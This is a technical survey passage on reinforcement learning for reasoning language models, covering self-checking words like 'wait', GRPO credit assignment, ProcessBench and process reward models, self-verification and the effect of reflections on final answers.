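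Kou and colleagues tracked how often many open models used the word "wait" over the course of training. In 18 of the runs they examined, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that rarely used the word. Its frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of these runs, although accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases, such as "recheck", therefore probably account for most of the link that Hu and colleagues found between reflective wording and longer responses.

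The exception was a run on Qwen3-4B, where the base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to introduce corrections. Training can therefore amplify a word that the base model almost never writes, but this appears to be unusual.

In most models the word came from training data. OLMo-3 almost never wrote it until a middle stage of training that included reasoning traces, after which it wrote the word about four times per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3's developers later used reinforcement learning, which raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate did not rise, so even a common marker becomes more frequent only under some training recipes.

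Checking can also disappear during training. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model did not write "Wait" once in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. In that run, solutions that hit the length limit earned no reward, which would favour brevity, but the word also vanished when the researchers raised the limit. Presumably, solutions with "Wait" succeeded less often than those without, so GRPO made the word less likely.

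These counts are limited as evidence about checking, partly because a model can check its work without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* mentions a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never used "aha" language. Kou and colleagues looked for other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", and found that none took the place of "wait", but they may have missed checks in plainer words.

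Much of the accuracy gain may also be the recovery of an ability that the usual template of instructions had suppressed, which would not require any checking. In their measurements, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues found that the same base model already solved 69.0% when given only the question.

Counting behaviours rather than words requires a person or model to label them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracks verification and backtracking through training runs, using GPT-4o to label them. Such labels can be badly wrong. When Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the estimated share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. With one language model's labels for the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. With a second model's labels, it rose, as it had with the experts'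 labels.

### Adding the behaviour before training

The studies of base models are observational, and models that reflect from the start differ from others in many ways. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment instead in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used two base models of 3 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote seven sets of example solutions that displayed different behaviours, such as backtracking, verifying a result or setting subgoals. They trained the models on one of these sets, a step they call priming, and then applied reinforcement learning.

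Both models improved substantially after priming with sets that included backtracking. This mattered most for Llama, which had gained much less than Qwen from reinforcement learning alone. Extra tokens without the behaviours did not help, so longer responses cannot explain the result. Priming with an empty chain of thought was harmful, because Qwen then stopped exploring the behaviours it had used before. The formula predicts this, since training barely changes the probability of a behaviour when that probability is near zero.

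Llama also improved after priming with example solutions that were wrong but showed checking and backtracking. This suggests that learning these behaviours mattered more than seeing correct solutions.

Countdown is a favourable case for this hypothesis because the natural way to solve it is to try combinations until one reaches the target, and each check takes one line of arithmetic. In competition mathematics, a policy can also improve by choosing better methods or making fewer slips, and the runs that gained accuracy without "wait" may have improved in these ways. The priming experiments show that existing habits can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds, but not that every improvement depends on checking.

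### Does GRPO already contain step values?

The formula for checks treats a solution as a single choice. Real rollouts branch at many points, and the credit GRPO assigns depends on where they branch. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO implicitly assigns a value to any opening that several rollouts share.

Suppose a group has ten rollouts, five of them correct, so the credits are again +1 and −1. Four of the ten begin with the same 50 tokens, and three of those four are correct. The tokens in the shared opening then receive +1, +1, +1 and −1, a total of +2. The result would be the same if a PRM had scored the opening at 0.75, the success rate of the rollouts that continue from it, and GRPO had standardized that score:

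4 × (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = +2

The 0.75 is a Monte Carlo estimate of step value. Kazemnejad and colleagues obtained such estimates by sampling continuations specifically for that purpose, whereas here the other rollouts in the group serve as the continuations. Where the four rollouts diverge, the next tokens get their values from smaller subgroups, and once a rollout has separated from all the others, its tokens get only its own final reward.

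The proof assumes that the loss gives every token in the group equal weight, as many current implementations do. The original formula divides by length, so a short rollout would count for more than a long one in the value of their shared opening. The proof also assumes only one policy update per batch, because later updates bring in a limit on how far probabilities may move, which breaks the equality. Training runs often make more than one update per batch.

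Sullivan and Koller measured how often rollouts share an opening while training a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. With six rollouts per group, only 12 of about 6,700 groups had no shared opening, and with 36 per group, all 1,100 groups had one. This is a lenient test, because two rollouts that both start with "Okay, so" count as sharing an opening. The proportion of tokens inside a shared opening is more important, and it rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, when the policy's solutions were becoming more alike.

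A check usually comes too late in a solution to be part of an opening shared with other solutions, so it gets no value of its own. The proof describes the existing update in a different way without adding information to it.

The description did lead to a new method, which divides a token's weight by the number of rollouts that share it. This keeps a common opening from dominating the update, but the update no longer follows the average reward exactly. The method raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks in three of four comparisons, such as from 48.4% to 55.8% for the distilled R1 model. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so these averages are uncertain.

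### Does rewarding the answer also make the steps correct?

A checking habit is only one of the things an answer reward might encourage. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it also makes the reasoning itself more correct. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a correct chain of thought, β the same probability after a flawed one, and p the share of chains that are correct. In a large group, the average credits are

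correct chain: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed chain: −p(α − β)/σ

Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes correct chains more common. They assume that α is greater than β, which they call logical coherence. Under this assumption, correct chains get positive credit on average and flawed chains get negative credit.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't specific to logic. It repeats the calculation for checks with "is correct" in place of "contains a check", and it works for any property that is correlated with right answers. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct" with "long" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. They also concede that the premise can fail, because a base model may reason incorrectly in a way that happens to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce the mistake. Positive average credit also doesn't guarantee that correct chains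 become more common, because updates change the probabilities of tokens, and correct and flawed chains share tokens.

Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. Yang Yue and colleagues had found that base models catch up with their trained versions on this measure when K is large enough, and inferred that training adds no new reasoning. Wen and colleagues respond that base models often reach right answers by bad reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B assumes that a rhombus is a square and still gives the correct answer, 480.

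Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If D of G sampled solutions meet this standard, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose that 5 of 10 solutions have the right answer and only 2 of those have a correct chain. Pass@3 is then 0.92, while CoT-Pass@3 is 0.53.

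One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model had clearly higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, since the base model also found correct solutions within a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

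The main weakness is that the labels for which chains were correct came from another language model, with 8 billion parameters. It graded each chain three times, and the researchers reported separate results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. They also checked some of its grades on hard problems by hand. Three grades from one model can share the same mistake, so repeating the grading removes less error than using three independent graders would.

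Occasional leniency by the judge can't easily explain the trained model's lead. At K = 1,024, one wrongly approved chain is enough to count a problem as solved, and this would mainly help the base model, which often reaches correct answers by luck. Bias against the base model's style is a more serious possibility. The judge had instructions to look for missing steps and incomplete justification, so a base model that writes tersely may fail even when its reasoning is valid. Some of the lead could therefore come from fuller explanations rather than better reasoning. Having people grade a random sample of chains from both models would help settle this.

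Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and had the same judge check its rollouts. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct chains rose from the first steps onward, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet many of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. An answer reward can do little about these flaws. If 99% of the answers to a question are right, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no wrong answer, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

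## Do reasoning models judge steps better than trained process reward models?

A policy trained only on final answers still writes flawed steps, but it may be good at recognizing them when asked. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, argue that reinforcement learning on problem solving gives a model the abilities of a PRM as a by-product, so a separate PRM may not be needed. Their main evidence comes from ProcessBench, the benchmark of solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step.

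### How ProcessBench scores a judge

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the judge must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Let E be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and C the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

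score = 2EC/(E + C)

The overall result is the average of the scores on the four sets.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained to solve math problems, came close to approving everything on GSM8K. It accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its score was 26.8. An ordinary average would have been 57.8.

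A perfect score is probably unattainable, because the experts often disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time, although they could consult a reference solution.

### The comparison from 2025

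Feng and colleagues asked general language models to judge the ProcessBench solutions and compared these models with trained PRMs. The middle columns of this table are averages over the four sets.

| Judge | Errors located (%) | Sound solutions passed (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model | 81.9 | 95.1 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.5 | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 83.5 |
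| Qwen's PRM, 72B | 71.4 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.3 | 89.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen's PRM, 7B | 62.7 | 88.8 | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.2 | 79.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 33.9 | 95.5 | 49.3 |

QwQ-32B and R1 scored about five points higher than the best PRM, mainly because they located more of the errors. Among models with 7 billion parameters, however, Qwen's PRM scored 20 points higher than the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That model learned by imitating R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of its own, so its low score is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning would affect a model of that size.

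### Better judgement or a longer analysis?

The reasoning models and the PRMs in this comparison differ in how they judge steps as well as in how they were trained. An ordinary PRM reads the solution once and outputs one number per step. QwQ-32B and R1 first write a long analysis, in which they can redo the arithmetic or solve the whole problem themselves.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the analysis matters by running the same models with thinking mode off and on. On ProcessBench, thinking raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 59.3 to 75.7 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1. Qwen3-8B had the same weights in both conditions, so the extra text accounts for its whole 16-point gain. With thinking on, it also outscored Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, but not Universal-PRM-7B, which scored 77.8. The reversal among small models in the 2025 comparison therefore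 seems to reflect the weakness of one distilled model.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only about one point from turning on thinking mode. Sun and colleagues asked every model for a critique, so these two may have reasoned in their visible answers even with thinking mode off.

The training histories also weaken the claim that outcome-only rewards produce good judges. Before its reinforcement learning, R1 imitated selected examples of long reasoning, and its later training included general data and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1-Zero, which skipped the examples, would have been a better test, but Feng and colleagues did not include it. After training only on text that R1 had produced, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 27 points higher than the same-sized Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which suggests that imitation can supply much of the ability to judge steps.

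In one direct test, Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematical problems, rewarding final answers, and measured its accuracy and ProcessBench score during training. The two rose together on all four problem sets. On GSM8K and MATH, the ProcessBench score jumped within the first 80 steps, while accuracy rose more gradually. The researchers infer that the model learned to recognize valid reasoning before it could reliably produce it.

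Part of the early jump may come from the model learning to answer in the requested format, which would raise its score quickly without improving its judgement. A base model has had little practice in following instructions, and ProcessBench gives no credit for unreadable verdicts. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in problem solving when they removed the usual template. Counting the unreadable verdicts at each stage of Feng and colleagues' run would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

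### Do better solvers make better judges?

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the abilities to solve problems and to judge solutions are related within a single model. They sorted the 3,400 ProcessBench cases by whether the model could solve the problem itself and whether it judged the given solution correctly. They then used a chi-square test to compare these counts with those expected if the two abilities were unrelated.

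QwQ-32B, for example, gave the right verdict in 80.7% of all cases and failed to solve the problem in 738 of them. If the abilities to judge and to solve were unrelated, about 596 of its verdicts in those 738 cases would have been right. Only 530 were, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The counts for four models give the following rates.

| Model | Right verdicts when it solved the problem | Right verdicts when it did not |
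|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they do not show that learning to solve problems makes a model a better judge, because some problems are harder both to solve and to judge. Pooling the four sets strengthens this effect, since Omni-MATH is harder than GSM8K in both respects. Most tests within single sets are still significant, with exceptions such as QwQ-32B on MATH (p = 0.125).

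The instruction-tuned model's judging accuracy is 42 points higher on problems it solved than on problems it failed. The gap is only 11 points for QwQ-32B, which judged 72% of solutions correctly even when it had failed the problem itself. This is plausible because one false line of algebra is enough to reject a solution. In the reasoning models, judging therefore depends less on solving than the paper suggests when it says the two skills "co-evolve".

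In another experiment, Feng and colleagues gave each model its own solution as a reference while it judged. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 45.1 to 63.9, but R1's fell from 83.5 to 81.1 and QwQ-32B's from 83.7 to 83.0. The team concludes that R1 and QwQ-32B had already learned this kind of judgement through reinforcement learning. A more specific explanation is that both models work out an answer while they judge, so a solution written earlier adds little and can mislead them if it is wrong. Differences of two or three points may also be noise, since the paper gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a score of 45.1 in this experiment and 49.3 in the main comparison.

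### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Most ProcessBench solutions are short, averaging five to nine steps, and were written by models other than the judge. A policy that verifies its own work has a harder task, because it must start checking without being asked and find its own mistakes in a much longer, unfinished text.

Feng and colleagues came closer to this situation with a method they call Self-PRM. The model samples many solutions to a problem and is then asked to judge each finished one, and the system keeps the solution the model rates highest. They tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each, and on CNMO24, a Chinese competition with 18. With 64 samples per problem, their percentages convert to these numbers of problems.

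| Selection rule | QwQ-32B, solved out of 78 | DeepSeek-R1, solved out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 64 | 64 |
| Self-PRM | 66 | 66 |
| Perfect selection | 73 | 72 |

The paper describes Self-PRM as a consistent improvement and cites QwQ-32B's rise from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem in thirty. Across all three competitions, Self-PRM solved two more problems than voting for each model, while a perfect selector would have solved eight or nine more. QwQ-32B's lead over voting was three problems with 32 samples and fell to two with 64. Self-PRM was never worse than voting in these tests, but the gains are too small to rule out luck.

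Qwen's PRM did no better than voting, so Feng and colleagues conclude that current PRMs cannot help strong reasoning models. But they ranked each solution by its lowest step score, which weakens this conclusion because QwQ-32B and R1 often correct their own mistakes. A PRM that judged only the last step, or one trained on self-correcting solutions, might have done better.

### When a model accepts its own wrong answers

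Self-PRM did worst on the hardest problems. QwQ-32B solved the first CNMO24 problem in 3 of 64 attempts. When it judged its own 64 solutions, it accepted 55, of which 2 were correct.

Even a good judge could have low precision on this problem, because so few of the solutions were right. A judge that accepted 90% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones would be correct in only about 31% of its acceptances. A fairer standard is a random choice among the 64 solutions, which would be right 4.7% of the time. QwQ-32B's acceptances were right 3.6% of the time, so its verdicts were no help here.

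By the same standard, R1's precision on this problem was below chance. R1 accepted 39 of its solutions, and 10 of those were right, a precision of 25.6%. It had solved the problem in 19 of its 64 attempts, so a random choice would have been right 29.7% of the time. Feng and colleagues take R1's result as a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably, but its precision was higher than QwQ-32B's because it solved the problem more often, not because it judged better.

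The paper gives such counts for 12 hard problems with QwQ-32B and 14 with R1. Their totals measure a judge's two tasks separately.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |

Both models were somewhat more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, so their verdicts contain some information. But they rejected about two-thirds of the right solutions, whereas on ProcessBench they accepted nearly 90% of the sound ones. These problems are unusually hard, so the results don't represent how Self-PRM performs in general. Still, a judge is most useful on problems like these, because majority voting already finds the answer on easier ones.

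One plausible reason for the difference is that a model repeats its own misunderstandings. If it misreads a condition while solving a problem, it is likely to misread it again while judging the solution, but it has no such tendency to share another model's mistakes. False acceptances at this rate would also make the verdicts risky to use as a training reward.

### Can training make judgement worse?

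According to *Is PRM Necessary?*, a model's judgement improves along with its problem solving. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found cases in which the two diverged. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples and then applied GRPO in five areas: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and acting as an agent. Some models were trained on a single area, and one on a mixture of all five.

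Each model then judged its own work in two tests. In one it was given only the final answer, and in the other it was given only the reasoning and had to decide whether this was enough to support a correct answer. The study calls the second test process-based verification, although the model gives one verdict on the whole chain of thought rather than one on each step. The judging scores below are averages over mathematics, coding, science and following instructions.

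| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Agent tasks | 57.6 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five areas mixed | 81.2 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The mixed model was the best of these models at solving AIME problems but by far the worst at judging reasoning. The study suggests that its training favoured superficial patterns over rigorous evaluation. However, most of the drop in its judging score came from outside mathematics. The score fell from 91.8 to 86.2 on AIME 2024, but from 73.4 to 42.6 on science and from 72.3 to 27.5 on following instructions.

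The mixed model followed the instructions correctly in 93.5% of cases. If the judging score is the share of right verdicts, its score of 27.5 means that it rejected most of its own good reasoning, so the low score probably doesn't reflect a failure to notice errors. Some of those rejections may be an artefact, since the evaluation counted a missing verdict as a rejection. The test is also odd for this area, because a plan to write exactly three bullet points cannot show whether the final text has three. A strict judge could reasonably call such a plan insufficient.

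Across nine models, the study reports a correlation of −0.53 between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges reasoning. Recalculating it from the published scores without the mixed model gives roughly −0.35, and eight models are too few to distinguish that from no relationship. Each model also judged its own solutions, so better solvers judged different solutions, probably with fewer and subtler errors.

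The agent training result is therefore more interesting than the negative correlation. Agent training raised the score for judging reasoning by almost eight points, while accuracy on AIME barely changed. The study's explanation is that an agent must keep evaluating what its tools return, which gives it practice in monitoring a sequence of steps. If this holds in other models, the kind of training task matters more for a model's judgement than how much its problem-solving improves.

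### PRMs that reason before they score

If much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from writing an analysis, a PRM can gain the same advantage by writing one too. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a generative PRM that analyses each step in words, writes and runs a short program to check it, and reads the result. The score is the probability that the model then assigns to the word "Yes". Averaging the scores from several sampled analyses of the same step makes the judgement more accurate but takes more compute.

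The training labels come from sampled continuations. Because hard labels approve many slips that the completer repairs, Zhao and colleagues instead compare the success rate after the step with the rate before it:

P = V(prefix including the step) / V(prefix before the step)

A step counts as good if P is at least 0.8. In the invented multiplication example, the slip lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.1, so P is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and the step is bad even if one or two continuations still reach the right answer. The threshold is below 1 because requiring every step to improve the chance of success gave poor results. To make the ratios reliable, the team sampled 32 to 128 continuations per step, using the most for the hardest problems.

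QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a checking program for every step. The team kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts agreed with all the labels, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 problems. GenPRM starts from the distilled R1 models, so it is in effect a reasoning model with extra training in judging.

That extra training seems to help small models a great deal. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53.0 on ProcessBench when Feng and colleagues prompted it to judge steps. The GenPRM built on it scores 74.3 in a later comparison, about the same as Qwen's ordinary PRM of that size. Zhao and colleagues report that GenPRM outperforms Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM when it generates several analyses per step. A gain of this kind doesn't require human or sampled labels. Gadetsky and colleagues found that their unsupervised PRM's accuracy at locating errors in Omni-MATH solutions was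 15 percentage points higher than that of the model it came from.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) also trains generative PRMs from models with long chains of thought, and lengthens their analysis by making them continue when they would have stopped. It justifies this training by noting that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview had been of limited practical use as verifiers without it. But QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 on ProcessBench, and the finished QwQ-32B scored 83.7 without PRM training. The case for training a separate judge is weaker when the reasoning model is strong.

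### Judging a step with hindsight

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes its generative PRM more accurate by including later steps in the input. The model receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It checks whether the current step is consistent with earlier ones, is used reasonably by later ones, still helps answer the question, and is valid in itself. The later steps help with solutions that take detours, because they can show that the solution eventually corrects or uses a doubtful step.

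The 4-billion-parameter version's ProcessBench score fell from 72.3 to 56.3 without the later steps. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, this version reached 74.3, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 75.8. The paper calls this state of the art, but its comparison includes o1-mini, which scores 87.9, and leaves out QwQ-32B, R1 and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which also score higher.

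On a different benchmark, PRMBench, the small GPRM beat o1-mini by 73.9 to 68.8. The reversal may be due to how the errors in each benchmark arose. ProcessBench contains mistakes that models made on their own, while for PRMBench a language model inserted errors of predefined types into solutions. GPRM's training data contained errors inserted in much the same way.

Because GPRM scores each step in hindsight, using the rest of the solution, its score doesn't estimate the value of an unfinished prefix. This doesn't matter in Best-of-N or in credit assignment after a rollout, where the solutions are already complete. But to guide a solution as it is being written, the system has to finish every candidate before GPRM can score its next step. In a search with eight candidates, this increased the number of tokens by 72%, to about 262,000 per problem, and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks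 from 48.6% to 55.0%.

Even in the use that needs the fewest tokens, judging one finished solution, GPRM reads and writes about 19,000 tokens, while an ordinary PRM reads the solution once. A policy could use that many tokens to write several more short solutions and take a vote. In Best-of-8, the small GPRM scored only slightly higher than voting, at 50.1% against 48.0%.

### The newest comparisons, in mathematics and beyond

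By 2026, the difference on ProcessBench between good PRMs and prompted reasoning models was small. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found one of Qwen's PRMs strongest overall in a comparison of PRMs, and credits that model's large-scale step labels. The difference is much larger outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues measured it by collecting 3,595 solutions in science and logic and having people mark the first error in each. They used the same scoring rule as ProcessBench. The general models in this table had their thinking mode on.

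| Judge | ProcessBench | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the best PRM by 6 points on ProcessBench and by 27 points in science and logic. In those subjects, even Qwen3-8B did slightly better than a PRM nine times its size. Most of the PRMs were trained only on mathematics, so these results show that their judgement transfers poorly, not that PRMs must be worse in science and logic. VersaPRM, whose training covered other subjects, beat every 7-billion-parameter PRM on average despite a low ProcessBench score. On analogical reasoning it scored 54.2, compared with 52.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

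A difference of a few points between the best judges on ProcessBench is now weak evidence of which one is better. GPT-5.5 scored almost eight points lower than o1-mini, a much older and smaller model, although different teams ran the two tests. GPT-5.5 may be stricter than the annotators, since ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error and judges can disagree about how much justification a step needs. It may also have found some real errors that the annotators missed.

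On the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 with its thinking mode off named a step before the true first error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and missed the error in 18.1%. Qwen's large PRM named a step too early in 16.6% and missed the error in 56.7%. The same pattern held on average for the four best judges of each type. The PRMs missed 52.7% of the errors and the general models 26.6%, but the general models raised somewhat more false alarms. In credit assignment, a missed error leaves a bad step unpenalized, while a false alarm penalizes a good one. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two types of judge but did not test this.

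## Does a check inside the chain of thought change the answer?

A model that can find errors in a finished solution when asked may still write checks that have no effect on its own solution. A check affects the solution only if the policy would have continued differently without it. The cleanest test would be to copy the prefix just before a check, sample many continuations with checking allowed and many with it blocked, and compare the success rates. That takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to block checks without blocking anything else. Most of the evidence therefore comes from rougher measures, such as whether the answer changes after a check or whether altering a step changes the model's confidence.

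### Checks after the first answer

Reasoning models often continue after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of this extra text in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and people who checked 100 of the rollouts agreed with 94% of its marks. In the paper, a reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirmatory if both answers are right or if the same wrong answer is repeated, and corrective if a right answer replaces a wrong one.

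More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most models under 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but made the final answer only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first.

The share of reflections that are corrective understates the effect of checking. Most first answers are right, so there is usually nothing to correct. Repeated confirmations also lower the share. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new answer five times, only one reflection in six is corrective, even though that one determined the final answer.

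The share of wrong first answers that the later text corrects is a better measure, and another experiment by Kang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of it. A small detector model checked each line as Qwen3-8B generated it and ended the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. The fourth column of this table gives the estimate, which is the accuracy gained by continuing divided by the error rate at the first answer.

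| Problem set | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Accuracy with full reasoning | Share of errors removed by continuing | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% | 49.4% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% | 36.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% | 23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% | 28.4% |

On MATH-500, continuing removed more than half of the errors, a substantial effect given how little each reflection appears to help on its own. On the harder sets, it removed between a seventh and a fifth. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the detector must sometimes have stopped the model too early. The average loss from stopping was 3.8 points, which is more than reflections added for any of the eight models in the main analysis.

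### Is a confirming check wasted?

A check that confirms the answer can still be worth making, because its result isn't known in advance. Suppose first answers are right 80% of the time, and a check corrects half of the wrong ones and never changes a right one. Then checking raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, even though 90% of checks change nothing. A confirmation can also serve as a signal to stop reasoning.

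This defence justifies one confirmation better than several. The 100 rollouts that people checked contained 426 candidate answers, or about three reflections per rollout, and a policy with a good stopping rule would rarely need to confirm the same answer three times. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though more of their first answers to the hard problems were wrong.

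An external stopping rule can remove some of the waste. Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether a reflection was likely to correct the answer. If so, the system let Qwen3-8B continue until its third candidate answer. The average loss was 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 when always stopping at the first answer, and the system still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

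### Training on reflections improves the first answer

Models improve when they learn from text full of reflections, which is odd if reflections correct so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of long correct solutions, cutting each solution at its first candidate answer in one version, its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using 28 million tokens every time.

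When the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest version were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Their first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and the text after the first answer for only 0.3. The shortest version covered almost twice as many questions, so the advantage did not come from seeing more problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the model several ways to approach the same problem. The text before the first answer stayed about the same length, which suggests that the trained models had not learned to do their checking earlier.

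Training on examples of successful correction did not teach models to correct wrong answers either. For about 6,000 problems, the team had one solution that fixed a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend. In every version, the candidate answer that followed a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

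Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. In both models, training evidently improved the solving much more than the checking that followed.

### Checks before the first answer

All these figures leave out checks made before the first candidate answer, such as the correction of 170 to 180 in the invented example. If a model gets better at catching slips in its intermediate steps, its first answers become more accurate, and Kang and colleagues' analysis attributes the gain to the first try. R1's recovery from inserted errors in Silver and colleagues' experiment showed that such corrections can matter a great deal.

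Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (Forest of Errors), also looked inside the first solution. They describe errors as trees, in which later errors depend on a root error. When they corrected only the later errors, the root error kept producing new ones, but correcting the root slowed the spread considerably. An early check can therefore prevent errors that a later check would have to find one by one.

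To test whether a model can make such a correction, the team took errors from the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and inserted a prompt later in the reasoning to signal that something was wrong. The model could correct the error, refuse, or make what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic.

| Response to the prompt | Within the first solution | In later solutions |
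|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

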